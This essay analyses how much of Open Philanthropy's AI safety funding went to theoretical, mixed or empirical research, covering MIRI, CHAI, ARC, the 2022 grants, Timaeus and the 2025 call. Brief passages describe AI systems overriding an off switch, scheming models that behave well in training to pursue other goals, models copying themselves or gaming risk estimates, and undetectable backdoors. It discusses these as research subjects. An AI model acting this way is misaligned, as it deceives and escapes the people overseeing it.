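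Six months before the $3.75 million grant, MIRI was starting exploratory research that it would keep private at least until late 2017, and was hiring software engineers to build and test ideas (MIRI, *2017 Updates and Strategy*, 2017). By December, MIRI (2017) wanted about ten new research staff within two years, mostly engineers who could help run experiments. A year later it was still hiring for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace" (MIRI, 2018). Open Philanthropy had increased its support largely because of a piece of mathematics, and MIRI then put much of its effort into programming. Open Philanthropy must have expected some of this, since its announcement listed research engineers among the people whose salaries the grant would pay.

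The fullest public account of the new programme is MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI hoped the alternative would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They also experimented with some specific alignment problems. By default, MIRI would no longer publish its results.

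Most of what MIRI wrote about this programme suggests that it counts as theoretical work. MIRI called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without talking nonsense, and said that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. It also admitted that outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. The software resembles the small experiments that theorists run to check ideas, though it occupied a team of engineers for several years.

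Nobody outside MIRI can confirm this, however, because MIRI kept the code and most of the results private. The description comes from MIRI's own post, which was meant partly to recruit engineers. Anyone who needs to see the research output before classifying the work would have to call the programme mixed.

MIRI's later account of the project gives weak support to reading it as theory. In MIRI's December 2020 update, executive director Nate Soares again described the goal as new foundations for AI that people could align. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI repeated the verdict in its 2024 strategy update. The failure doesn't affect theory's share, because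 Open Philanthropy paid for the attempt. Since such work may never produce a finished result, a coder has to classify it by what the researchers were trying to produce.

The verdict applied only to the programme begun in 2017. MIRI continued its agent foundations research throughout, and nearly all the work it published in 2020 was theoretical. This included Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents mathematically without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. But the unpublished programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and MIRI warned that its public work did not represent the whole.

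MIRI adds $14.6 million to the narrow count for 2016 to 2021 if it is classified as mainly theoretical throughout, but only $500,000 if it is classified as mixed from 2017. The first classification seems to better reflect MIRI's aims, but anyone who uses it should also report the result of the second.

Some of the money also paid for training. The plans for the 2019 grant included a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships, and MIRI had been running similar programmes for years. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports spending of just over $3.75 million in 2018, including about $170,000 on interns and $54,000 on stipends for people retraining as alignment researchers. Those two items are 6% of the total, and the workshops would add to this, but MIRI didn't give their full cost. Open Philanthropy had made a separate $150,000 grant for the stipends, which belongs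 under capacity building. Excluding a tenth of MIRI's general support as training would reduce its share of the full 2017 list without OpenAI from 41.8% to 39.3%, a much smaller change than the one from reclassifying the research.

### CHAI's mixture of models and experiments

CHAI received more than MIRI over the period. Its two main grants total $17.5 million, so the broad count depends even more on CHAI than on MIRI.

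Open Philanthropy made the first grant mainly to help build a field. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, it hoped that a centre led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and would establish the subject within academic computer science. Some of the possible research topics were conceptual, such as what an ideal system of values would be like and how to trade off one person's interests against another's. Others involved getting machines to learn values from text and video. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, emphasised the practical side, describing a plan to train AI systems and robots to understand what a person really wants.

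Even a single topic at CHAI can be theoretical or empirical. Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives particular prominence to inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns how to behave from the rewards it receives. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour, such as a person making coffee. A researcher can prove which explanations the behaviour rules out, or train a robot on recordings of people and measure how well it guesses their preferences.

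CHAI has also modelled machines that can override their own off switch. A toy version can be worked out with pencil and paper. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3 to its owner. If it simply acts, the expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off, and the owner knows which value is correct, the bad action never happens and the expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner knows what the action is worth and the robot doesn't. Whether real systems can be made to reason like this is an empirical question.

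Other grants show that CHAI also ran experiments. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 to continue its work with the centre, including a year of support for machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI another $1,126,160 for a computing cluster for CHAI, which proofs about an off switch would not require, and for someone to help manage it.

CHAI is therefore a clear case of mixed work, and its grant dominates the 2016 total. If its grant and MIRI's were the only technical grants that year, theory's share would be 8.3% on the narrow count, 54.1% on the split count and 100% on the broad count. The 2021 renewal adds $12.0 million to the mixed category. Open Philanthropy said the money would let the centre expand its research and student training, but didn't indicate how much would go to theory. It also updated the amount in April 2024, so older copies of the database may have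 a different figure for 2021.

### Spreading awards over their terms

The early years look erratic partly because Open Philanthropy awarded several years of support at once. MIRI's general support shows the difference between awards and payments, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2017 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2019 | 2.65 | 2.84 |
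| 2020 | 7.70 | 4.38 |
| 2021 | 0 | 4.38 |
| Total | 14.60 | 14.60 |

The payments for 2017 and 2018 come from MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) and its review of 2018. MIRI (2020) reported $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, which combines the new grant with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant. The 2019 figure is the remainder, assuming that the last $1.25 million of the 2017 grant arrived that year. The 2016 grant is counted entirely in 2016, although it ran into 2017.

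MIRI's support never falls when counted by year of payment, but when counted by year of award it drops to zero in 2018 and 2021, and its 2020 peak is more than double its 2017 peak. In 2018, Open Philanthropy made no new award to MIRI but paid the second instalment of an earlier grant, whose total was three times the size of that instalment. The gap in awards that year therefore doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in MIRI.

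Spreading the other grants over their terms also changes the yearly shares. OpenAI's $30 million becomes $10 million a year, so it lowers theory's share for three years instead of lowering it more sharply in one. Among the other 2017 grants, MIRI's share rises from 41.8% of the money awarded to 49.1% of the yearly amounts, because MIRI's grant ran for three years and the main university grants ran for four. Including a fifth of CHAI's 2016 grant in the yearly total lowers MIRI's share to 34.2% without OpenAI, or 9.2% with it.

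Even payment dates don't show exactly when research happened. MIRI raised $5.8 million from all its donors in 2017 and spent about $2.1 million. At the end of 2019, it was aiming to hold enough cash for 15 to 18 months (MIRI 2019). Some of the money Open Philanthropy paid in one year must have covered salaries in the next.

Adding several years together removes most of the spikes without needing the grants' terms. From 2016 to 2021, MIRI received 23% of the money awarded to the three organisations, or 45% excluding OpenAI. (These figures include Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, a $200,000 supplement, but not the grants through BERI.) Excluding OpenAI nearly doubles MIRI's share over this period, whereas it raised the share almost sixfold in the three-grant sum for 2017.

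CHAI's 2021 grant can still distort the result because it runs for five years. If the centre spends it evenly, about $9.6 million falls after 2021. Excluding that amount raises MIRI's share of the three organisations' money to 28%, or to 64% if OpenAI is also excluded.

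## The 2022 grants counted entry by entry

An early copy of the database, saved before Open Philanthropy revised several of the amounts, has 39 grants from 2022 that carry the AI label and don't look like policy work. They total $61.2 million, within 2% of the $62.1 million that Barnes found for technical grants other than evaluations. The two lists may not contain exactly the same grants, but their totals are close enough that sorting one list gives a good idea of how much theory the other could contain.

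### The larger grants

The 20 largest grants account for 97% of the money. In the table, "outside" marks a grant that mainly pays for something other than technical safety research, such as training or forecasting.

| Grant | Amount | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment projects with deep learning (April 2022) | $14,459,002 | Mixed | More than 20 recipients, no separate amounts |
| MIT, AI trends and impacts | $13,277,348 | Outside | Studies AI's course and effects |
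| Redwood Research, general support | $10,700,000 | Empirical | Mostly experiments on language models |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | $5,160,000 | Empirical | Research mostly experimental; also advocacy |
| MATS (four grants) | $5,050,775 | Outside | Training |
| Epoch, general support | $1,960,000 | Outside | Tracks and forecasts AI progress |
| AI Fellowship, 2022 class | $1,840,000 | Outside | Support for doctoral students |
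| Alignment Research Center (two grants) | $1,515,000 | Theoretical | Mainly mathematical and conceptual work |
| Hofvarpnir Studios, computing cluster | $1,443,540 | Empirical | Computing for experiments |
| BERI, collaboration with CHAI | $1,126,160 | Empirical | Mostly a computing cluster |
| FAR AI, general support | $625,000 | Empirical | Mostly experiments |
| Northeastern University, interpretability | $562,128 | Empirical | Studies the insides of language models |
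| Fund for Alignment Research | $463,693 | Empirical | Misalignment in language models |
| AI Impacts, general support | $364,893 | Outside | Forecasting |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $343,235 | Empirical | Inputs that fool AI systems |
| National Academies, safety-critical machine learning | $309,441 | Outside | Writes expert reports |

By this sorting, $1.5 million was for theoretical work, $14.5 million for mixed work and $20.4 million for empirical work. The remaining $22.8 million, over a third of the money, was not for technical safety research.

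The MIT grant inflates the total more than any other. Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* describes it as four years of support for Neil Thompson's research on "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing". It belongs in neither the theory total nor the technical safety total, because Thompson studied where AI is heading and how it will affect the world, not how to make AI systems safe. A coder might still file it under theory, since mathematical models count as theoretical work, and that would add 21 percentage points to theory's share.

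Barnes almost certainly included this grant in his total, because the other 38 grants come to only $47.9 million. Removing it from his total leaves $48.8 million and makes any estimate of theory's share 27% larger.

Redwood's label is based on the lab's work in 2022, which was mostly training language models and studying their internals. Open Philanthropy described Redwood only as a non-profit focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests, which could equally describe a group doing theory. The label also leaves out any theory Redwood did. If a tenth of its $10.7 million had paid for theory, that would be $1.07 million, or about 70% of what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received that year.

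The $5.2 million in general support for the Center for AI Safety is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy describes the centre's work as research, field-building and advocacy, so part of the money didn't pay for research. The centre also ran a fellowship for philosophers, which would count as theory if they mostly produced conceptual arguments. But Open Philanthropy supported that fellowship with a separate $1,433,000 grant that is not among the 2022 entries, so "empirical" seems the best single label for the general support.

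Some of the money for MATS and the AI Fellowship may have paid for theory. MATS alone received more than three times as much as ARC in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* describes five years of support for eleven doctoral students in machine learning. A couple of Open Philanthropy's profiles of the fellows mention theory. One fellow was interested in "empirical and theoretical research" on safety, and another studied the theory of how deep learning systems generalise. If two of the students were theorists and everyone received the same amount, the two would account for about $335,000, or half a percentage point of Barnes's total.

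The 19 smaller grants, none above $250,000, add up to just under $2.0 million. Most of their titles are clear enough, such as those for hackathons or an office at Harvard. Three are not:

- $153,820 for Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri at Stanford, which Good Ventures describes only as research on AI alignment
- $110,000 for "Independent AI Alignment Research" by Jérémy Scheurer
- $100,000 for "AI Alignment Research" by Jacob Steinhardt

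If all three paid entirely for theory, they would add 0.6 percentage points.

Open Philanthropy also granted $175,000 to Daniel Dewey, the former programme officer who had studied MIRI's research agenda, to work on a website about the risks of AI and on proposals for experiments. A written proposal for an experiment is a conceptual argument about empirical work, so careful coders could disagree about whether to count this grant as theory. The choice would change theory's share by at most 0.3 percentage points.

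### The two grants to ARC

The summaries of ARC's two general support grants don't help much in classifying them, because neither mentions theory or evaluations. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support* reproduces the summary for the $265,000 grant of March 2022, which describes ARC as developing alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and scale to future systems. Open Philanthropy wrote nearly the same about the $1.25 million grant of November 2022.

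In March 2022 ARC was essentially a small theory group. It worked mainly on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The researchers would propose a method of training a model to answer honestly, then look for a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest model. If they found one, they changed the method and started again. They could do this without training anything, so the $265,000 grant counts as theoretical.

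By November ARC had two teams. The theory team was working on heuristic arguments, which are ways of estimating a mathematical quantity without proof. For example, if two parts of a neural network are each active on a tenth of inputs, a sensible first estimate is that both are active on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. Someone who finds a reason why the two parts are connected then revises the estimate. ARC hoped to turn this kind of reasoning into a general theory that could explain what a network does.

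ARC's evaluation team, meanwhile, was doing clearly empirical work, testing whether language models could acquire money and computing power and copy themselves to new machines.

There is no public figure for how the teams divided the November grant, but its term allows a rough guess. The grant ran for two years, and the evaluation team left ARC after about 13 months to become METR, a separate organisation that evaluates AI models. If the teams shared the money equally until the separation and the theory team kept the rest, evaluations used about 27% of the grant:

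13/24 × ½ × $1,250,000 ≈ $339,000

The true amount could be higher, since the departing team may have grown faster or taken unspent money with it. Still, "mainly theoretical" seems a fair description of the whole grant. ARC's grants together make up 2.4% of Barnes's total. A stricter coder who calls the November grant mixed would count only the $265,000, or 0.4%.

The November grant may be weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's interest in theory than its size suggests. Earlier in 2022, ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set the money aside for FTX's customers and creditors, and that it had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It returned the money, less expenses, by 2024.

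Open Philanthropy's grant was for exactly the same amount. ARC didn't name the supporters it had in mind, so this could be a coincidence. But if Open Philanthropy was replacing the FTX grant, its own spending on theory went up while ARC had no more to spend than before.

### The bundled entry of April 2022

The April 2022 entry is more than nine times the size of the two ARC grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names 24 recipients and gives a single total of $14,459,002. It groups the recipients by research direction: interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest, with two people under "other". It doesn't describe any of the projects, so a coder has to classify them by what each person usually works on.

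Most of the recipients are experimental researchers. Five seem more likely than the rest to have proposed something theoretical.

David McAllester and James Payor are the most likely theorists on the list. McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, is known for theorems that limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Payor, listed without an institution, is the namesake of a lemma about when computer programs that can reason about one another will cooperate.

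The other three are harder to classify. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan works on game theory but often uses simulation. David Blei, a statistician at Columbia University, develops probabilistic models and also fits them to data. Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago says in the Future of Life Institute's *Victor Veitch* that his main safety interest is applying causality to trustworthy machine learning. This can mean proving when a model has learned a real cause or measuring whether it has.

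This doesn't establish that their projects were theoretical, and the funding terms suggest that most weren't. In the call behind the entry, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems*, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to outline their planned steps, including any experiments. The call left some room for theory, since one suggestion was to develop "definitions and concepts" for research on truthful AI. But a theorist who applied would probably have planned to test the theory on a real network, which would make the grant mixed.

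Neither the original entry nor its later versions give any recipient's budget. The call gives a rough limit, since applicants were expected to request at most $1 million per project, for at most two years, unless they explained why they needed more. The 24 recipients received an average of about $602,000.

### Narrowing the range

Counting ARC and the whole bundled entry as theory gives $16.0 million, or 26% of Barnes's total. This uses the maximum for the bundled entry, which would be correct only if all 24 recipients spent every dollar on theory. That is close to impossible, since Open Philanthropy asked for projects that worked with deep learning systems. The split count gives 14%.

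The limit of $1 million per project gives a much lower ceiling. If each of the five plausible theorists received the full $1 million and did only theory, they and ARC would account for $6.5 million, or 10.5% of Barnes's total. Even this is hard to believe, because the other 19 recipients, who had to pay for experiments, would then have averaged less than $500,000, under half of what each theorist received.

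If the five received average amounts instead, they would add $3.0 million, and theory's share would be 7.3%. If only half of their work was theoretical, the share would be 4.9%.

The same dollar amounts make up a larger share when the total excludes the MIT grant, and a still larger share when it includes only the research grants in the table.

| Counted as theory | Barnes's total ($62.1M) | Without MIT ($48.8M) | Research grants only ($36.4M) |
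|---|---|---|---|
| ARC only | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| ARC and half of five average projects | 4.9% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| ARC and five average projects | 7.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| ARC and five projects at $1 million each | 10.5% | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| ARC and the whole bundled entry | 25.7% | 32.7% | 43.9% |

The last column is closest to theory's share as defined here, because its total excludes training and forecasting. By that measure, theory probably received between 4% and 12% of the research money in 2022. The share would be 4% only if the bundled entry contained no theory, and 12% only if five people did nothing but theory under a call that was mostly about experiments, so a figure in between seems more likely.

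These figures could be too low if the empirical groups did much theory. They also depend on the labels for the other large grants. For example, labelling the Center for AI Safety as mixed would raise the broad count from 26% to 34% of Barnes's total, though that would be a generous reading of the centre's work.

### Amounts that changed later

A coder who downloads the database today will get a different total, because Open Philanthropy kept revising the bundled entry. It raised the entry to $15,700,072 in March 2024. A later copy of the list from Good Ventures has $16,306,737, and Good Ventures' page on the entry, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, shows $16,604,737 after an update in May 2025. Altogether the entry grew by $2.1 million, or 15%.

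The latest version also adds Surya Ganguli, Yonatan Belinkov, Daniel Kang and David Krueger, and drops the four people whom the original listed without an institution, including Payor. Individual budgets can't be worked out from these changes, because the total did not fall when the four names disappeared. The list of recipients follows the word "include", so it may be incomplete, and the four may still be part of the total. A coder who used only the latest version would see Ganguli, a physicist who does much theoretical work on neural networks, but not Payor.

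The revisions also show that the close match with Barnes's total is partly luck. He posted his analysis in October 2024, so his list should have had at least the March 2024 amount. That revision alone adds $1.24 million to the early copy, more than the $0.93 million gap between the two totals, so the lists must also differ elsewhere, perhaps because Barnes put a few borderline grants under policy.

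Other changes to the 2022 entries were small. Open Philanthropy now lists the startup costs of AI Safety Hub, a training organisation, at $203,959 instead of $235,000. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* lists $40,000 for a dataset project, compared with $30,000 in the early copy. A $58,141 grant for a university course appears under effective altruism in the early copy and under AI in Good Ventures' list. Several other amounts, including those for FAR AI and Northeastern University, are the same in a later Open Philanthropy listing.

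If the whole bundled entry counts as theory, using its latest amount raises theory's share of the early copy's total from 26.1% to 28.6%. The entry is still dated April 2022, so a count by award year puts all $2.1 million of the later increases in 2022, even though Open Philanthropy may have decided to give some of that money as late as 2025.

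## The 2025 call for proposals and theory about neural networks

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a public call for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on it over five months. The call described 21 research areas in detail, including what Open Philanthropy would fund in each and how keen it was to do so, which makes it unusually useful for counting theory grants. The theory Open Philanthropy asked for had little in common with the work MIRI had done with its grants.

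Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and Open Philanthropy could spend well over $40 million in total if the applications were good enough. It warned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to identify the most important research objectively. The rankings are therefore better evidence of what the staff felt able to judge than of what they thought would matter most.

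### Theory's place among the 21 areas

Open Philanthropy put the areas into five groups. Five areas set attackers against defenders of an AI system, five deal with sophisticated misbehaviour such as tricking human raters, and seven deal with understanding or using what goes on inside a model. The other two groups have two areas each, and those four areas contain most of the theory.

Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as its favourites and marked three with a dagger, which meant that proposals would face a high bar. Seven of the eight starred areas are experimental. The four areas nearest to theory did as follows:

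| Area | What researchers would produce | Ranking | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misbehaviour | Ways to calculate the chance of a very unlikely output | Favourite for people with strong theoretical backgrounds | Mixed |
| Inductive biases | Theories of what training makes networks learn | No mark | Theoretical or mixed |
| Conceptual clarity | Arguments about AI risk and the nature of agents | High bar | Theoretical |
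| Aligning superintelligence | Entirely new research programmes | High bar | Depends on the proposal |

The area most likely to produce purely theoretical grants had a high bar, and the favoured area would mostly produce mixed ones. The third area with a dagger was the design of more transparent kinds of network. Applicants there had to plan on eventually building a working language model, so Open Philanthropy wasn't simply marking down anything far from experiments.

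Some theory could also be funded under the other groups. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, lists an idea about formal proofs under "toy models". For example, a small network might pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A proof that it always succeeds could check all 16,777,216 cases. Someone who understands how the network works may find a much shorter proof, so the proof's length could measure how well they understand it. A grant for this would probably be mixed, and its title might mention only interpretability.

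### Estimating rare misbehaviour

Open Philanthropy wanted better ways to estimate the probability of very rare failures, following up work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see no failures, just as she would with a perfectly safe model. Yet if people send the model a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day.

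One approach, called importance sampling, is to pick inputs that make failure more likely and then correct for that choice. It works only if the tester can find some failures, and a model might fail under conditions too strange for anyone to find.

Open Philanthropy was more excited about extrapolating from the model's internal activity. The tester measures something inside the network on ordinary inputs, such as how strongly the network leans towards the bad output, and fits a curve to the measurements. The far end of the curve gives the chance of failure. For example, if the measurements follow a normal distribution and failure happens six standard deviations above the average, the chance is about one in a billion, but a few thousand inputs are enough to fit the curve.

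But the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one near the middle, but it gives a chance of about one in 53,000, which is 19,000 times higher. The tester has few or no measurements that far out, so choosing the curve requires some understanding of how the network works. This is presumably why Open Philanthropy thought the subject suited theorists. It also preferred test cases in which ordinary sampling could still find the true rate, so that researchers could check their estimates.

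A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where Open Philanthropy (2025) also posted the guide, doubted that this work would do much for alignment itself. Ideally, a developer would train a model to lower its estimated risk, but the model might then learn to produce low estimates without becoming safer. The commenter didn't expect the methods to remain reliable under such training. The methods could still help a developer decide whether to release a model that hadn't been trained to lower the estimates.

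### What training tends to produce

Many networks can fit the same training data equally well, but training tends to arrive at some of them rather than others. This tendency is its inductive bias.

This matters for safety because a model can behave well in training for more than one reason. It may have the goals its developers intended, or it may be scheming, which means behaving well so that it can pursue a different goal later. If both kinds of model give the same answers in training, the training data doesn't favor either one, and the inductive bias determines which one the developers get.

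Researchers had already argued about this, but mostly without a solid mathematical basis. One argument is that a schemer needs extra computation to decide whether to pretend to cooperate, so a training process that favours quick computations would favour the honest model. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether ideas like this have a counterpart in realistic descriptions of how networks learn.

Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund work on the older puzzle of why networks do so well on data they weren't trained on. A classical result limits the gap between a model's error rate in training and its error rate on new data to roughly √(d ÷ n), ignoring constants, where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many patterns the network could fit. The value of d is typically at least about the number of adjustable weights in the network. For a network with a million weights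 and 50,000 training examples, the limit is about 4.5. This is useless because no error rate can exceed 1, yet such networks often work well in practice. Open Philanthropy conceded that the puzzle isn't directly about dangerous AI, but hoped that solving it would lead to better theories of how networks learn and organise information.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless preferred experiments wherever they could answer a question about today's language models. It also funded theory, mainly because some questions need an exhaustive search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-word prompts, so no experiment can show that a model behaves well on all of them. More capable models will make the search harder, and researchers may have reason to distrust those models' answers.

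Open Philanthropy also had a longer-term reason for funding theory. Many current safety techniques work only if the AI can't outsmart the people using them, so Open Philanthropy thought that superhuman systems would need a more principled theory of how AI behaves. It admitted in an early version of the call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), that fundamental research often takes decades to become useful. But it answered that AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, or that society might slow it down. Failing that, AI assistants might speed up the theory. This last argument is weaker support for paying theorists now, because assistants that good could also redo much of the theorists' work. Open Philanthropy replied that work today could make the assistants more reliable and lay the groundwork for automating the research.

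The guide also limited eligibility in this area to researchers who avoided relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and verified that real networks don't commonly violate their theoretical claims. Open Philanthropy also hoped to see regular experiments, first on toy models and then, as early as possible, on real language models. So a theorist who won a grant in this area would normally have to do some empirical work. Unless the public record shows that this work took little of the money, a cautious coder will classify the grant as mixed and leave it out of the narrow count.

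### Conceptual work and new approaches

Under "conceptual clarity", Open Philanthropy mainly wanted people who knew the debates about AI risk to write up their views. They could explain how a research programme was supposed to reduce risk, criticise a programme, or plan what to do if very powerful AI arrived soon. This counts as theoretical work because its main product is argument, though it is not mathematical theory.

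Open Philanthropy said it "may also" fund research into the nature of agency, which is the closest the call comes to agent foundations. Researchers could ask how to recognise an agent, which kinds of superintelligent mind would keep the same goals after thinking about them, or whether an AI's goals are distinct from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong track record in philosophically difficult subjects, and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals with some connection to experiments.

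Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. The topic had historically had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from bad ones. Open Philanthropy had also doubted its ability to judge this kind of research in 2016, but it treated that doubt as a reason to fund MIRI despite poor reviews, while in 2025 it treated a similar doubt as a reason to turn applicants away. The change may be smaller than it looks, because different people made these decisions and an open call has to deal with many weak applications.

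The remaining area was for entirely new ways of aligning superintelligent systems, in case none of the existing ones work. Applicants had to show past progress in a field with little feedback and explain how their idea would prevent or cope with scheming. Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months to people who needed time to develop a full proposal. It thought the field had failed to make clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with current language models on computing costs. A funded project could be mathematics or a new way of training networks, so a coder can't classify this area without seeing the projects.

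Two commenters on Open Philanthropy's forum post disagreed about whether such long shots were worth funding. One expected little from them and wanted more work on training methods that AI companies could eventually adopt, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems. The other was more excited about the long shots because they thought, with low confidence, that companies would find such training methods anyway if they made models more useful, and wouldn't use them otherwise. The first commenter found this odd, since anyone who doubts that ordinary research will be ready in time should doubt even more that a completely new idea will be. They disagreed mostly about what companies will do without outside help, and theory is only one kind of work that might supply what companies don't.

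### The Timaeus grants

The best-documented example of the newer kind of theory funding came shortly before the call. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for operating expenses to Timaeus, a research non-profit that uses singular learning theory to study how a model's training data and design affect the way it generalises. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* gives only the grants' total, $1,557,000.

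Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings produce the same outputs. For example, a model might multiply its input x by two adjustable numbers, a and b. If the right output is always 0, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. Ordinary statistical theory assumes a single best setting, so it doesn't apply to this model, and it usually doesn't apply to neural networks either.

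The theory gives each solution a score, and an ideal learner prefers the solution with the lower score:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complicated the solution is. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of adjustable settings. In the a × b example, λ is ½ rather than 1 because so many combinations of a and b work.

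In an invented example, a simple solution has an average error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has an average error of 0.10 and a λ of 30.

| Training examples | Score of simple solution | Score of complicated solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,276 | Simple |
| 40,000 | 4,506 | 4,318 | Complicated |

The preference switches at about 20,000 examples. If real networks behave similarly, they should develop in stages, and a researcher who can estimate λ might be able to see a new stage begin inside the network.

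But real networks learn by making many small corrections to their weights, so they may not behave like the ideal learner. Timaeus treated this as a question for experiments. In its first progress update, it wrote that the mathematics was established but nobody knew whether its central quantities could be estimated at a large enough scale, or whether its predictions held for realistic models.

Timaeus is therefore a mixed case. When it launched in 2023, it described an approach ranging from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. In a later appeal for donations, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus said it wanted to apply the research to practical safety problems and eventually to new kinds of evaluation. Soon after the January award, it was hiring research scientists and research engineers (Timaeus, 2025). Since the award was for operating expenses,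 Timaeus could presumably spend it on any of this.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson leads a complexity theory project at the University of Texas at Austin, where he planned to build a group of students and postdocs to work on theoretical computer science for alignment. Good Ventures lists the grant at $1,650,000 over three years, though one copy of the database omits the amount. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* dates the award to May 2025.

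One of the group's topics is cryptographic backdoors, which are flaws planted in a model that are as hard to find as a code is to break. A proof about them can show that a whole class of tests will fail, however carefully people run them. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson expected theory to play a smaller role in alignment than experiment, but argued that it was still needed because trying something and seeing it work isn't enough where safety is concerned.

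The two awards enter the three counts like this:

| Award | Kind | Narrow | Split | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Mixed | $0 | $778,500 | $1,557,000 |
| University of Texas | Theoretical | $1,650,000 | $1,650,000 | $1,650,000 |
| Total | | $1,650,000 | $2,428,500 | $3,207,000 |

A coder who thinks Timaeus does experiments mainly to support its mathematics could classify the award as theoretical, which would make all three totals $3,207,000. One who thinks Timaeus mainly measures networks, using the mathematics as a tool, would get $1,650,000 for all three. Both readings are defensible, but classifying the award as mixed fits Timaeus's own descriptions better.

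### Planned money and awarded money

Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million under the call, but there seems to be no public list of what it awarded. For its earlier call, on alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, it published a single entry dated April 2022 that named the recipients and gave a total. The entries it listed in early 2025 don't show which call, if any, a grant came from. By the middle of that year, it had stopped writing grant summaries, which might have included that information.

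The closest thing to an official result is Berger's statement that the call helped raise technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That increase of $111 million is nearly three times the $40 million Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the call, so either the call went far over budget, much of the growth came from elsewhere, or both. If exactly $40 million went out under the call in 2025, it would be about a quarter of the year's technical giving. Some of the grants may be dated 2026, because the form stayed open until mid-July for late and revised applications, and decisions on full proposals took around two months.

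A few recipients announced their own awards. In September 2025, TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute at Ohio State University, reported that its faculty member Huan Sun had won two competitive AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy. In December, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced a grant of $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer and more reliable. The Waterloo award's timing and size fit the call but don't prove a connection. Berger counted more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, which puts the average below $785,000.

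Some empirical groups raised far more than this. The safety research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving, one of several principal supporters, committed only part of that money.

Open Philanthropy never divided the call's budget by area. An equal split would give theory's four of the 21 areas 19% of the planned money, or $7.6 million. Leaving out the two areas with a high bar gives $3.8 million. The $7.6 million is probably too high, because theorists' projects usually cost less and applicants seem to have needed a background in experiments. Asked about common failings in proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) included a lack of machine learning project experience and advised people without it to find a partner or mentor who had some. There is no list of awards to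 check the estimate against.

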